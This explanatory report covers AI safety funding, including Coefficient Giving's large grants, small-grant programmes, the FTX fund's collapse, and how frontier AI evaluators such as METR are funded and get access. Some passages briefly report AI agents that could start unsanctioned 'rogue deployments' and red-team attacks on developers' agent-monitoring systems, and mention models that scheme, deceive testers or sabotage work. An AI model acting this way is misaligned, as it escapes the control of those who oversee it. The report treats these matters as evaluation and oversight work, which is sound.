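Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, began in June 2026 under the name Sequent. It uses AI systems to speed up mathematical and experimental research on alignment. Coefficient Giving awarded it a grant of up to $160 million, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of this, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation, compared with the four to six months Coefficient normally allows for a complex grant. The $160 million is about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

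Holding back a third of the money makes sense, because a new organisation cannot know how many good researchers it will attract. But Coefficient is the only funder for now. Resolution plans to seek large sums elsewhere only after it has shown some success, so no second donor will have judged the plan before then.

Sources give different figures for Coefficient Giving's support for Redwood Research. On 4 September, Stan (2026) wrote in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood ran on a $36 million grant. Five days later, Coefficient announced that its staff had recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years. The $70 million is the 2026 figure, and the $36 million almost certainly refers to earlier support.

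In the same post, Coefficient reported a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, more than double what it had given Epoch in the previous four years. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new institute 12 days after first speaking to him. Most of its catastrophic risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. Coefficient has also simplified approvals, so a typical grant now needs one person's agreement besides the investigator's.

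Project Tailwind, Coefficient's call for founders, offers money in stages. Manifund lists $200,000 to $2 million for "pre-seed" projects, $2 million to $20 million for "seed" projects and $20 million to more than $200 million for "scale". The blog Astral Codex Ten quotes Coefficient's explanation that the first stage is for developing an idea, the second for building an organisation, and anything larger for exceptional opportunities where the team has a strong track record. Stages let a funder learn more before it risks a large sum. But Coefficient says it prefers to bet big from the start when it has high conviction, and gives Resolution as its example.

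### Small grants and the cost of applying

By 1 November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 rapid and career transition grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them in 2026. This excludes its seed grants, for which it publishes no total. Career transition grants generally start at $20,000, so at most about 460 of the 1,276 can be career transition grants, and the rest must be rapid grants.

Two other small programmes are easier to analyse because they also published the number of applicants. The grantmaking.ai round funded 33 of 581 applications. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off, gave $132,000 in its first round to eight of more than 100 applicants.

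The cost of competing for this money depends on the number of applications A, the hours h that each one takes, the value w of an hour and the total T that the funder gives:

cost as a share of the money = A × h × w / T

The table assumes that an hour is worth $50 and that an application to grantmaking.ai or the Corrigibility Research Fund takes five hours. It assumes five applications per grant and 45 minutes per application for BlueDot, and 200 hours for Resolution. The 45 minutes is the time BlueDot gives for its longer form, and the other figures are guesses.

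| Grant or programme | Grants | Total | Average | Cost of applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient to Resolution | 1 | $160M | $160M | 0.006% |
| grantmaking.ai | 33 | $1M | $30,303 | 15% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | 8 | $132,000 | $16,500 | at least 19% |
| BlueDot | 1,276 | $9.15M | $7,171 | 2.6% |

Doubling the hours for grantmaking.ai would raise the value of applicants' time to 29% of the money granted. The figure for Resolution leaves out organisations that approached Coefficient and got nothing, but even a hundred of them spending 20 hours each would raise it only to 0.07%. BlueDot makes the smallest grants in the table, but if these assumptions are roughly right, it wastes much less of applicants' time than the next two programmes. A short form and a reasonable chance of success therefore matter more than the size of the grant.

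Rejected applicants to grantmaking.ai may not have wasted all their time either, because Lightcone Commons imports applications from there.

This convenience comes with less scrutiny. BlueDot's staff of around 20 make about four grants a day and also run its courses, so they cannot investigate each applicant the way Coefficient does. That is reasonable when a typical mistake costs a few thousand dollars. BlueDot could find out whether the grants work by checking in 2028 how many recipients of career grants still work in the field.

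The $160 million for Resolution would have paid for about 22,000 BlueDot grants, though there are probably not that many people worth funding. Small grants also could not easily replace Resolution, which aims to have researchers in several areas work closely together with plenty of computing power.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried and other leaders of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. It started in February 2022 and gave well over $100 million across all its causes within months. That November, FTX went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned, and many recipients never got the money the fund had promised them.

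*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on the oversight of AI companies, estimates that AI safety lost about $32 million a year when the fund closed. The estimate is rough at best, since the fund did not last a full year. The essay is also inconsistent, giving $336 million first as Coefficient's spending on AI safety and later as its spending on all causes. If the estimate is about right, the field lost a funder roughly as large as the Survival and Flourishing Fund was in 2023.

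FTX's estate asked organisations that had already received grants to return them. American bankruptcy law allows an estate to recover some of the gifts a company made in the two years before its bankruptcy, because the money should have gone to its creditors. Effective Ventures, which then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed in 2023 to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its charities in 2022.

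Although a large advance payment normally protects an organisation from a funder's later troubles, here it created a possible debt, and a group that had spent the money on salaries could not recover it from its staff. Groups with several smaller funders were safer because only part of their income was in doubt.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, invited organisations that had lost FTX money to apply for replacement grants. This saved some projects but left the field more dependent on its largest funder.

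FTX's collapse is closer to a natural experiment than most funding changes because it failed for reasons unrelated to its grantees' work. A researcher could compare the groups FTX had paid in full with those still waiting for money, to see which survived, which staff they lost and which projects they dropped.

### Good Ventures leaves some causes

In June 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several smaller causes through Open Philanthropy. These causes made up less than 5% of Open Philanthropy's yearly grants and included wild animal welfare and the possible minds of AI systems. Most AI safety groups lost nothing, but the decision could remove most of the income of the few groups affected. Open Philanthropy had recommended $2.5 million for the Wild Animal Initiative, for example. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, also lost its support.

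Good Ventures had plenty of money. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna gave more than $600 million in the financial year 2025 and still had about $21 billion, roughly half of it in the foundation. Good Ventures has since sped up its giving. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) describes new commitments to global health alone that are several times its yearly giving in 2025. An organisation that depends on such a donor is more at risk from the donor changing his mind than from the money running out.

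Other funders replaced some of what was lost. The Survival and Flourishing Fund backed Lightcone Infrastructure in 2025, Macroscopic funds work on the welfare of AI systems, and Longview has run a private fund on digital minds. In 2026 Moskovitz joined the donors to Lightcone Commons, which Lightcone's head runs. Within about two years, his money was therefore going to the same community again, although other people now recommend where it goes.

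### Redwood's missing revenue

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* opens with the fall in Redwood's revenue from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, using it to show how fragile independent safety research is. The essay allows that a grant may simply have run out. The figures, from ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, are correct, but the drop looks much less dramatic alongside the other figures in the same tax filings.

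| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.90M | $2.34M | $11.56M |
| 2022 | $11.97M | $12.76M | $10.85M |
| 2023 | $9.40M | $12.59M | $8.30M |
| 2024 | $0.01M | $2.92M | $6.50M |

Redwood appears to have recorded the whole of an 18-month grant from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Open Philanthropy, which had also supported Redwood in 2021, recommended $10.7 million for the 18 months. Adding $1.27 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives $11.97 million, exactly Redwood's contributions for 2022. Redwood uses accrual accounting, according to Siviq, a website that presents charities' tax returns. Under American accounting rules, a charity that does this normally records an unconditional grant in full when the funder commits it, even if the money has to last several years.

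The 2023 figure also includes money for Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley that Redwood then ran for people from about 20 organisations. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space* records $3 million for it in June 2023, on top of $5.3 million in general support for Redwood that year. Constellation then became a separate charity, and Redwood passed on a $4.34 million grant reserved for it, according to the charity database Cause IQ. GrantExec, another database, puts all of Redwood's grants to others in 2023 at $5.1 million, or 40% of its spending. Open Philanthropy later gave Constellation $3.2 million directly, which might previously have gone through Redwood's accounts.

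The essay also mentions that Redwood's assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million. But its liabilities also fell, by $3.6 million, so its net assets dropped by only $1.8 million. Over all four years Redwood took in $36.0 million and spent $30.6 million. It began 2024 with almost three years' spending in reserve and ended it with more than two.

Even excluding the grants it passed on, Redwood's spending fell from $7.5 million in 2023 to $2.2 million in 2024, when it reported six employees. Part of the fall must come from Constellation's departure. Four of Redwood's best-paid technical staff left between June and November 2023, before the year without contributions, so a sudden loss of income was not why they left. The accounts don't show whether Redwood had chosen to become smaller or expected less money.

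Such swings are common in organisations that depend on a few large grants. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists METR's 2024 revenue as $13.6 million and its spending as $8.2 million. A group's reserves and several years of spending are a better guide to whether it is in financial trouble than one year's revenue.

Redwood still depended heavily on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's first four grants, worth $9.42 million, equal about two thirds of the contributions Redwood received in 2021, and its later grants equal nearly nine tenths of those received in 2022 and 2023. Redwood survived 2024 comfortably because Open Philanthropy had given it so much beforehand.

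### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in grants of between $10,000 and $150,000 for individuals and new projects. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, usually in 100 to 200 grants. Its public database lists only $1.2 million in 20 grants for 2025. The fund had already stopped doing most of its work when its parent, EA Funds, closed it in August 2026.

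The fund's departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. Larger foundations also tend to find these grants awkward, so applicants had needed the fund. Several managers planned to keep making grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons.

The fund had about $3.7 million left. It set aside roughly $2.8 million for people who had already applied, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The successor has a full-time head and makes grants of about the same size. It aims to answer within six to eight weeks, though applicants may wait longer, according to its application form. By 1 November it had published no grants, but the database did not yet include the quarter in which its first grants would appear.

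BlueDot now makes far more small grants than the Long-Term Future Fund ever did. In September 2026 it also took over Coefficient's programme for people changing careers. This has probably made applying easier for many people, since BlueDot decides in days. But more than a third of the $71 million BlueDot has raised came from Coefficient. Applicants for small grants have more places to apply than in 2025, but several of these funders depend on the same donors.

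### Stability and dependence

A large grant makes it easier to hire, and it can also give an organisation time to abandon a plan that is not working. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, according to MIRI (2024). It spent $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year, cut back its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy, and later built teams for communications and technical governance. If it had needed a new grant every year, it would have found it harder to admit that its main research was in doubt. The large gifts also meant that for several years MIRI did not have to convince new donors that it was using the money well.

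Groups without such reserves can run into trouble quickly. The forum post *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* describes how Apart Research, which trains new researchers, sought $954,800 in 21 days. The money would have paid for eight staff and other costs for about a year, and without it Apart expected to shrink or close. Coordinal Research, a small group that built tools for safety research, asked Coefficient for $1 million and was turned down. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes a post-mortem in which Coordinal's founder complained of "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them" and of spending his own savings between grants. He also wrote that AI companies had released similar tools, so Coefficient may have been right to refuse, but Coordinal had no other funder of comparable size to turn to.

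Ending a large grant is difficult. If Coefficient lost confidence in Resolution, it would have to choose between paying for work it no longer believed in and closing an organisation with no other income. Resolution could hardly refuse strong advice from Coefficient. Neither can easily leave the arrangement, so warnings about the research may be taken less seriously than they should be. Coefficient has a partial way out because $52 million depends on hiring and computing, but that money does not depend on whether the research succeeds.

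A large grant may also discourage other donors, who see that a group has enough money and give elsewhere. In September 2026, Scott Alexander told readers of Astral Codex Ten that "the billionaires have most of the obvious things covered", and suggested that small donors look at political groups and candidates who cannot take some institutional money. This is sensible advice for any one donor, but if many follow it, the best-known safety groups will have few supporters besides the billionaires.

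Most of the funding FAR.AI announced may have come from one funder, although the title of *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* suggests a broad base. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces the record of a single Coefficient grant for $28.7 million over three years, made in September 2025. If FAR.AI counted all of it, the grant made up more than nine tenths of a $30 million total. Coefficient may not have driven other funders away, since FAR.AI might have raised less from everybody without it. Matching pledges would address the problem more directly.

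### How fast organisations can absorb money

Coefficient argues that money now is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. It also expects a wave of new donors, partly from AI companies, and wants larger organisations ready to use their donations. If AI share prices fall, those organisations could be left with more staff than donors will fund.

Some recipients will have to grow very fast. Redwood's new grant is worth more than $35 million a year, twelve times its total spending in 2024, though its spending has surely grown since. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. BlueDot grew from 6 to 20 people in six months and wants to reach about 50 within another year. Tsimerman's institute hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and have up to 100 that September.

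All the grantees will compete for some of the same researchers, managers and accountants. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, and Coefficient encourages other grantees to raise salaries too. Higher pay should bring people into the field from AI companies. But when people only move from one safety group to another, the field spends more for the same work, and groups with small grants lose their staff first. Money for computing is easier to spend quickly because buying computing doesn't require recruiting.

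People who know the field disagree about whether organisations or funders are the bottleneck. Coefficient says its staff's time is the main limit, but also that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* thought funders were too slow, and named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Even if all five could do so at once, the $50 million would be only a seventh of what Coefficient committed in August 2026. At that pace, funders soon run out of established groups to expand and have to back new ones they know much less about, such as Resolution.

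## Who pays the evaluators of frontier AI: mapping studies and disclosures

METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates, more than five times its 2024 revenue. An evaluator with this much philanthropic money does not need to charge the companies it tests, but it still needs access to their unreleased models and internal records, and often their permission to publish its findings.

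### Tracing evaluations to their funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is the most direct attempt so far to trace who pays evaluators. The researchers mapped 519 evaluations by taking every one cited in 75 public system cards, identifying who carried it out, and tracing that evaluator's funders.

Developers ran about 353 of these evaluations (68%) themselves. The remaining 166 or so average 2.2 per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some of them receive money from developers they help evaluate.

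The 68% counts evaluations without weighting them by effort or importance, so a developer's routine run of a multiple-choice test counts as much as an outsider's month of work on a dangerous capability. Developers also have good reason to run many tests themselves, because they need results throughout training. Still, the figure shows that most of what a reader learns from a system card comes from the company selling the model.

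The study also found that the funding behind the evaluators comes from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and that it is significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. The comparison with chance matters because even a random allocation leaves some funders with more recipients than others. Suppose that m funding links fall at random on n equally likely funders. The expected sum of squared shares is then

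H = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)/m

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 funders have 60 links between them. If the links were assigned at random, H would average about 0.066, slightly above the 0.05 of a perfectly even split. If four funders had 11 links each and the other sixteen had one each, H would be 0.139. A researcher can reassign the links at random thousands of times and count how often H is at least that high. If it almost never is, chance is a poor explanation for the concentration.

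However, the result rules out chance but not other innocent explanations for the concentration. Nobody would expect the money to look random, because foundations choose their subjects and few have chosen AI evaluation.

The study's most serious limit, which it acknowledges, is that it can map only what evaluators and funders disclose. Evaluators keep some relationships secret for legitimate reasons. METR sorts information about its funding, policy work and relationships with developers into six confidentiality levels, from public to known only within a small internal group. For unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames. Undisclosed ties would make the real network denser than the visible one, and an evaluator that publishes everything could appear to have more ties than a secretive competitor.

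System cards also leave out some outside work, because developers decide what to cite. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) examined evaluations of matters such as bias, privacy, environmental costs and labour practices. It found that outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously than developers, whose reporting was sparse and in some areas declining. Outsiders therefore do a larger share of the evaluation in these areas than a count from system cards would suggest. But only developers can report authoritatively on where their training data came from or what their infrastructure costs.

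### Written rules on money and conflicts

METR and Apollo Research have taken opposite positions on payment. METR relies on donors instead of fees. Its named supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Astralis, Longview's pooled funds and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR is unusual in not listing Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, although several of its supporters also fund other safety groups.

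Apollo generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should grow into an established industry in which evaluators earn a proper income. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome. It also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, since a company could otherwise reward a mild report with a donation a few months later.

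Each policy has a drawback. Because METR refuses to charge, donors pay for work that is useful to some of the world's richest companies. Apollo charges its customers, but it then depends on their repeat business. Anyone at Apollo considered to have a financial interest in a company must withdraw from evaluating it, but this rule does not remove the organisation's own interest in winning the next contract.

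Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, wrote on the forum LessWrong that losing official relationships with AI developers would be a disappointment for Redwood but "by no means an existential threat". Much of Redwood's research does not need such relationships, so it is freer to criticise developers than an organisation that mainly tests unreleased models, but it still relies on Coefficient's grants.

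Epoch AI mostly publishes data and benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. It promises not to lobby or advocate any particular stance on AI policy. It has taken developer money for at least one project. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reports that OpenAI supported the creation of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and that Epoch disclosed this support in December 2024.

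The table compares the four with the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it had built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams. Cells are blank where the organisations' cited statements do not cover a point.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Redwood Research | Epoch AI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from developers | None | Fair market price, never dependent on the result | | OpenAI supported FrontierMath | Has a public budget |
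| Computing credits | Accepts free tokens | No grants or investments outside the contract | | | |
| Model access | Internal models and data in some projects | A team inside OpenAI | Tested OpenAI's internal monitoring with METR | | Priority access to leading models |
| Review before publication | Companies may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | | | |
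| Staff shareholdings | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Excludes people with a financial interest from the evaluation | | | |
| Disclosure | Names donors; marks reports made in partnership with developers | Publishes a summary of its conflict policy | | Lists funders on its website | |

The row on computing is the least informative. METR describes its free tokens as "significant" but does not give their monetary value in its funding statement, so readers cannot compare them with its cash income. MATS has shown that such gifts can be given a monetary value.

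Evaluators have begun to agree on common standards. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), in 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions covering model access, pay that depends on results, and recusal.

### Dependence through access

Evaluators that replace developer funding with donations still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Adan and colleagues point out that developers decide who receives access and in what form. Researchers who probe models without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes third-party assessments as valuable "when implemented in appropriate contexts", but unless the law requires an assessment, the developer usually decides which contexts are appropriate.

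METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve were partnerships, all concerning models from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR wrote the other three with no company involvement, and they concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba that anyone could download. Whether METR writes more gently about its partners cannot be judged from this list, because the partners' models also differ from the others in ability and origin.

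Developers also control how long a test lasts. Some demand "razor-thin" turnaround times, according to Kalkar and colleagues. An evaluator with a few days can run tests it has already prepared, but may have no time to follow up a strange result. Longer projects have become more common in 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and later one employee from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both projects found new vulnerabilities.

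The kind of access also matters. Adan and colleagues note that someone who can only send questions to a model and read the replies cannot carry out many rigorous audits. In a pilot exercise in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. An outsider could not have reached that conclusion using only the companies' public products.

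METR made concessions to get this access, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes them unusually frankly. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the report itself, an improvement on earlier agreements that required METR to submit certain reports for approval. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

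All four named companies stayed to the end, but a company could leave without this being disclosed, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth dropped out. A company with something to hide would have had the most reason to leave, and the published findings might then make the industry look better than it is.

METR also acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected its judgement. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. These omissions are not evidence that METR hid anything important, since a careful author might cut a weak and irrelevant claim anyway. But this is a rare first-hand admission that dependence on access affected a published report, even though METR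 took no fee from any of the companies.

Shlegeris explains why better rules will not entirely remove the difficulty. If an evaluator makes its best guess whenever a company withholds information, a company doing worse than expected gains by staying quiet. If the evaluator assumes the worst, the company can truthfully tell its staff that the evaluator doesn't know what is going on. He also thinks easy comparisons between companies pressure the worst ones but make all of them less willing to share private information.

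In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic then worked with the consultancy Accenture to create a full-service evaluation practice. Evaluators inside a company should learn much more than those who receive a login for a few days. But as long as the companies choose whom to admit, they can favour evaluators whose questions suit them.

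### The charge that evaluators are not independent

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, think donors should stop funding evaluations. They argue that an evaluation helps only if somebody can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and that no outside evaluation has ever blocked or delayed a release. They also object that evaluators let companies continue until an outsider demonstrates a danger. Because experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, the campaigners say companies should have to show that their work is safe before they continue.

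The campaigners' third argument concerns evaluators' independence. Companies decide when evaluators get access and under which confidentiality terms. The campaigners also object that evaluators and companies share staff and friends. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes, METR's founder, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Senior people at the UK institute have also come from these companies. According to the campaigners, insiders at evaluation organisations have said privately that they would lose access if they publicly criticised the companies.

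Defenders of evaluation reply that there are laws on AI, including the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California and New York, and that legislators find it easier to require outside tests when people already know how to run them. The Illinois audit requirement fits this argument, though an annual audit does not by itself prevent the release of a dangerous model. On the burden of proof, they answer that somebody has to persuade legislators before companies face any obligation, and that evaluators' results can help. Both sides could be right, because evaluations may help bring about regulation and, until it arrives, make unregulated releases look more responsible than they are.

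The defenders are also right that few people outside the companies understand frontier models. Financial regulators recruit from banks for the same reason. Past employment alone is weak evidence of bias, and in METR's case, Barnes's decision to refuse the companies' money is evidence against bias. The defenders concede more on access, and one called the fear of losing it a much better criticism than the list of former employers.

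METR's leadership has accepted part of the criticism. Barnes told 80,000 Hours in an interview that METR's tests up to then had not provided meaningful oversight. METR had worked under confidentiality agreements and had no formal authority to raise an alarm. Its 2026 agreements gave it more freedom, so the interview is better evidence about its early work than about its current position.

The claim about insiders is harder to assess because it includes no names and no case in which a company cut off a critic. An evaluator might fear being cut off even if no company intended it, and could soften a report without being asked. Small evaluators have more to fear than METR, because a company could not drop METR without attracting attention.

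### Evaluators' incentives to alarm

The usual worry is that evaluators will be too lenient with developers, but Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that they also have reasons to produce dramatic results. News that a model "can" scheme or help with a cyberattack attracts journalists and readers, who pay little attention to whether it did so in 1% or 50% of tests. Evaluators therefore gain more attention by showing what a model can do than by measuring how often it would do it.

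Developers can benefit from the same results, because customers and investors can also take a report that a model is alarmingly good at hacking as a sign that it is very capable. Leicht thinks developers encourage such findings through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature in system cards. If he is right, an alarming report about a model's abilities is poor evidence that the evaluator is independent.

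Leicht also objects that many prominent evaluators share donors with policy groups that want the law to require evaluations, so these groups are in effect campaigning for more work for their donors' other grantees. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* supports the claim that the circle of funders is small, but it does not show that the donors coordinated the campaigns. A shared belief that evaluations reduce risk would produce the same pattern. Leicht's concern is mainly political, since opponents can use these ties to discredit a sound evaluation.

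Leicht's example is Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and was also involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks later resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost support because of it.

People can also disagree about what a result means. If a model deceives its testers after they tell it to pursue a goal at all costs, one reader may see a dangerous ability and another a model following instructions. Leicht adds that people get used to ignoring alarming results when those results lead to no action. He wants evaluations to end in a clear recommendation, ranging from unrestricted release to no release. This would also make an evaluator's independence easier to judge, because a company cannot promote a model with advice against releasing it.

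### What evaluators' critical findings show

The best answers to the charge of dependence are reports that a developer would not welcome. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and stated that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Because METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning, its review is better evidence of independence than a demonstration of what Claude can do.

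METR published both its original review and an updated version, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can check whether the criticism became milder. METR notes that Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence and that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. The review also does not establish that the risk was high, because Anthropic's conclusion could be correct even if its argument was poor.

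METR had been more favourable in October 2025, when it agreed with the company's assessment that the risk of Anthropic's models sabotaging work was low. For that review, METR read unredacted internal documents and asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions on a checklist, but it could not publish the answers at the time. Readers need such material more when a report is favourable than when it is critical, because they have to judge whether the evaluator was right to be reassured.

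Three months after the critical review, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than before. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that critics automatically lose access. But it is only one case, involving the best-known evaluator and a company that was publicly calling for outside scrutiny at the time, so we can infer little from it about how another developer would treat a small evaluator with no reputation.

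METR spent 11 weeks investigating how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It received internal test scores and data on training and staffing, and held about 15 interviews with key employees. On 5 November 2026 it reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI.

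Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, according to a METR statement that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still report what access it had received, that material was missing, and whether its findings depended on that material. The remaining evidence included informal polls and interviews in which users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* People are poor judges of their own productivity, so readers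 who see mainly this kind of evidence have good reason to doubt a conclusion that the redacted evidence might support well.

The philosopher Toby Ord read the public test scores differently, arguing that one unusually large training run explains part of the jump and that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement because Anthropic holds the evidence that would decide it. Shlegeris calls turning private evidence into public conclusions "evidence-laundering". He does not intend the term as an insult, and the practice may be the only way to learn anything about a company's commercial secrets. But readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgement, which makes its funding and its relationship with the company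 more important.

Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring once its AI sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it reported a speedup of less than two times. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, so Anthropic's statement was accurate but omitted how close it was to the threshold. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its planned share sale that it has crossed the threshold.

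This makes it unlikely that METR exaggerated the acceleration to please donors who fear AI. But rapid progress also appeals to potential buyers of Anthropic's shares, so this conclusion was less damaging to the company than some others METR might have reached. A finding that Anthropic's security was too weak to protect the new models would have tested the relationship more.

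## Disputed cases of influence by funders

METR publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning and kept its access. In other cases, critics have alleged that money or access changed what an organisation found, disclosed or decided. The table lists five such cases and shows how far the parties' own documents confirm the ties.

| Case | Who supported whom | When it became public | Confirmed by the parties' documents |
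|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to OpenAI | Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million | March 2017 | Yes, except for Holden Karnofsky's later job at Anthropic |
| FrontierMath | OpenAI paid Epoch AI | December 2024, a month after the benchmark | Yes, except for the amount |
| SaferAI's ratings | Jaan Tallinn reportedly funds SaferAI | Unclear | No |
| Report on OpenAI's agents | OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access and about $400,000 in credits | August 2026, in the report | Yes |
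| Youth AI Safety Institute | Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest help to fund it | May 2026, at its launch | Yes, except for the amounts |

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a general support grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Good Ventures recorded the same terms. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee its safety and governance work.

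Open Philanthropy openly set out to influence OpenAI. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a broader proposal. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from the work it would fund. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

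Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, criticised Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI as a high price for a board seat. A possible defence was that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend that much on AI and no other organisation could absorb it. Hoffman replied that this contradicted Open Philanthropy's own explanation, which gave the partnership with OpenAI as the reason for the grant.

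Whether the seat was worth the money depends on what Karnofsky changed at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a fuller one after three years, and the first question on its list was whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities. That would be hard to answer even with the board's minutes, because OpenAI's leaders, who Open Philanthropy believed already shared its concern about the risks of advanced AI, might have made the same decisions without him.

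Personal ties may also have given OpenAI influence over Open Philanthropy. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties on the grant page, which OpenAI's staff reviewed before publication. It also wrote that it had discussed the grant with its technical advisers, whose views were a large part of why it considered OpenAI one of the two most suitable partners. It did not say whether Amodei and Christiano took part in those discussions.

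The ties may still have made no difference. A foundation that wanted a voice inside a leading AI developer had few alternatives, because the other suitable partner, DeepMind, belonged to Google and had little need of a grant. Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations, but it did not publish their opinions, which would be a useful check.

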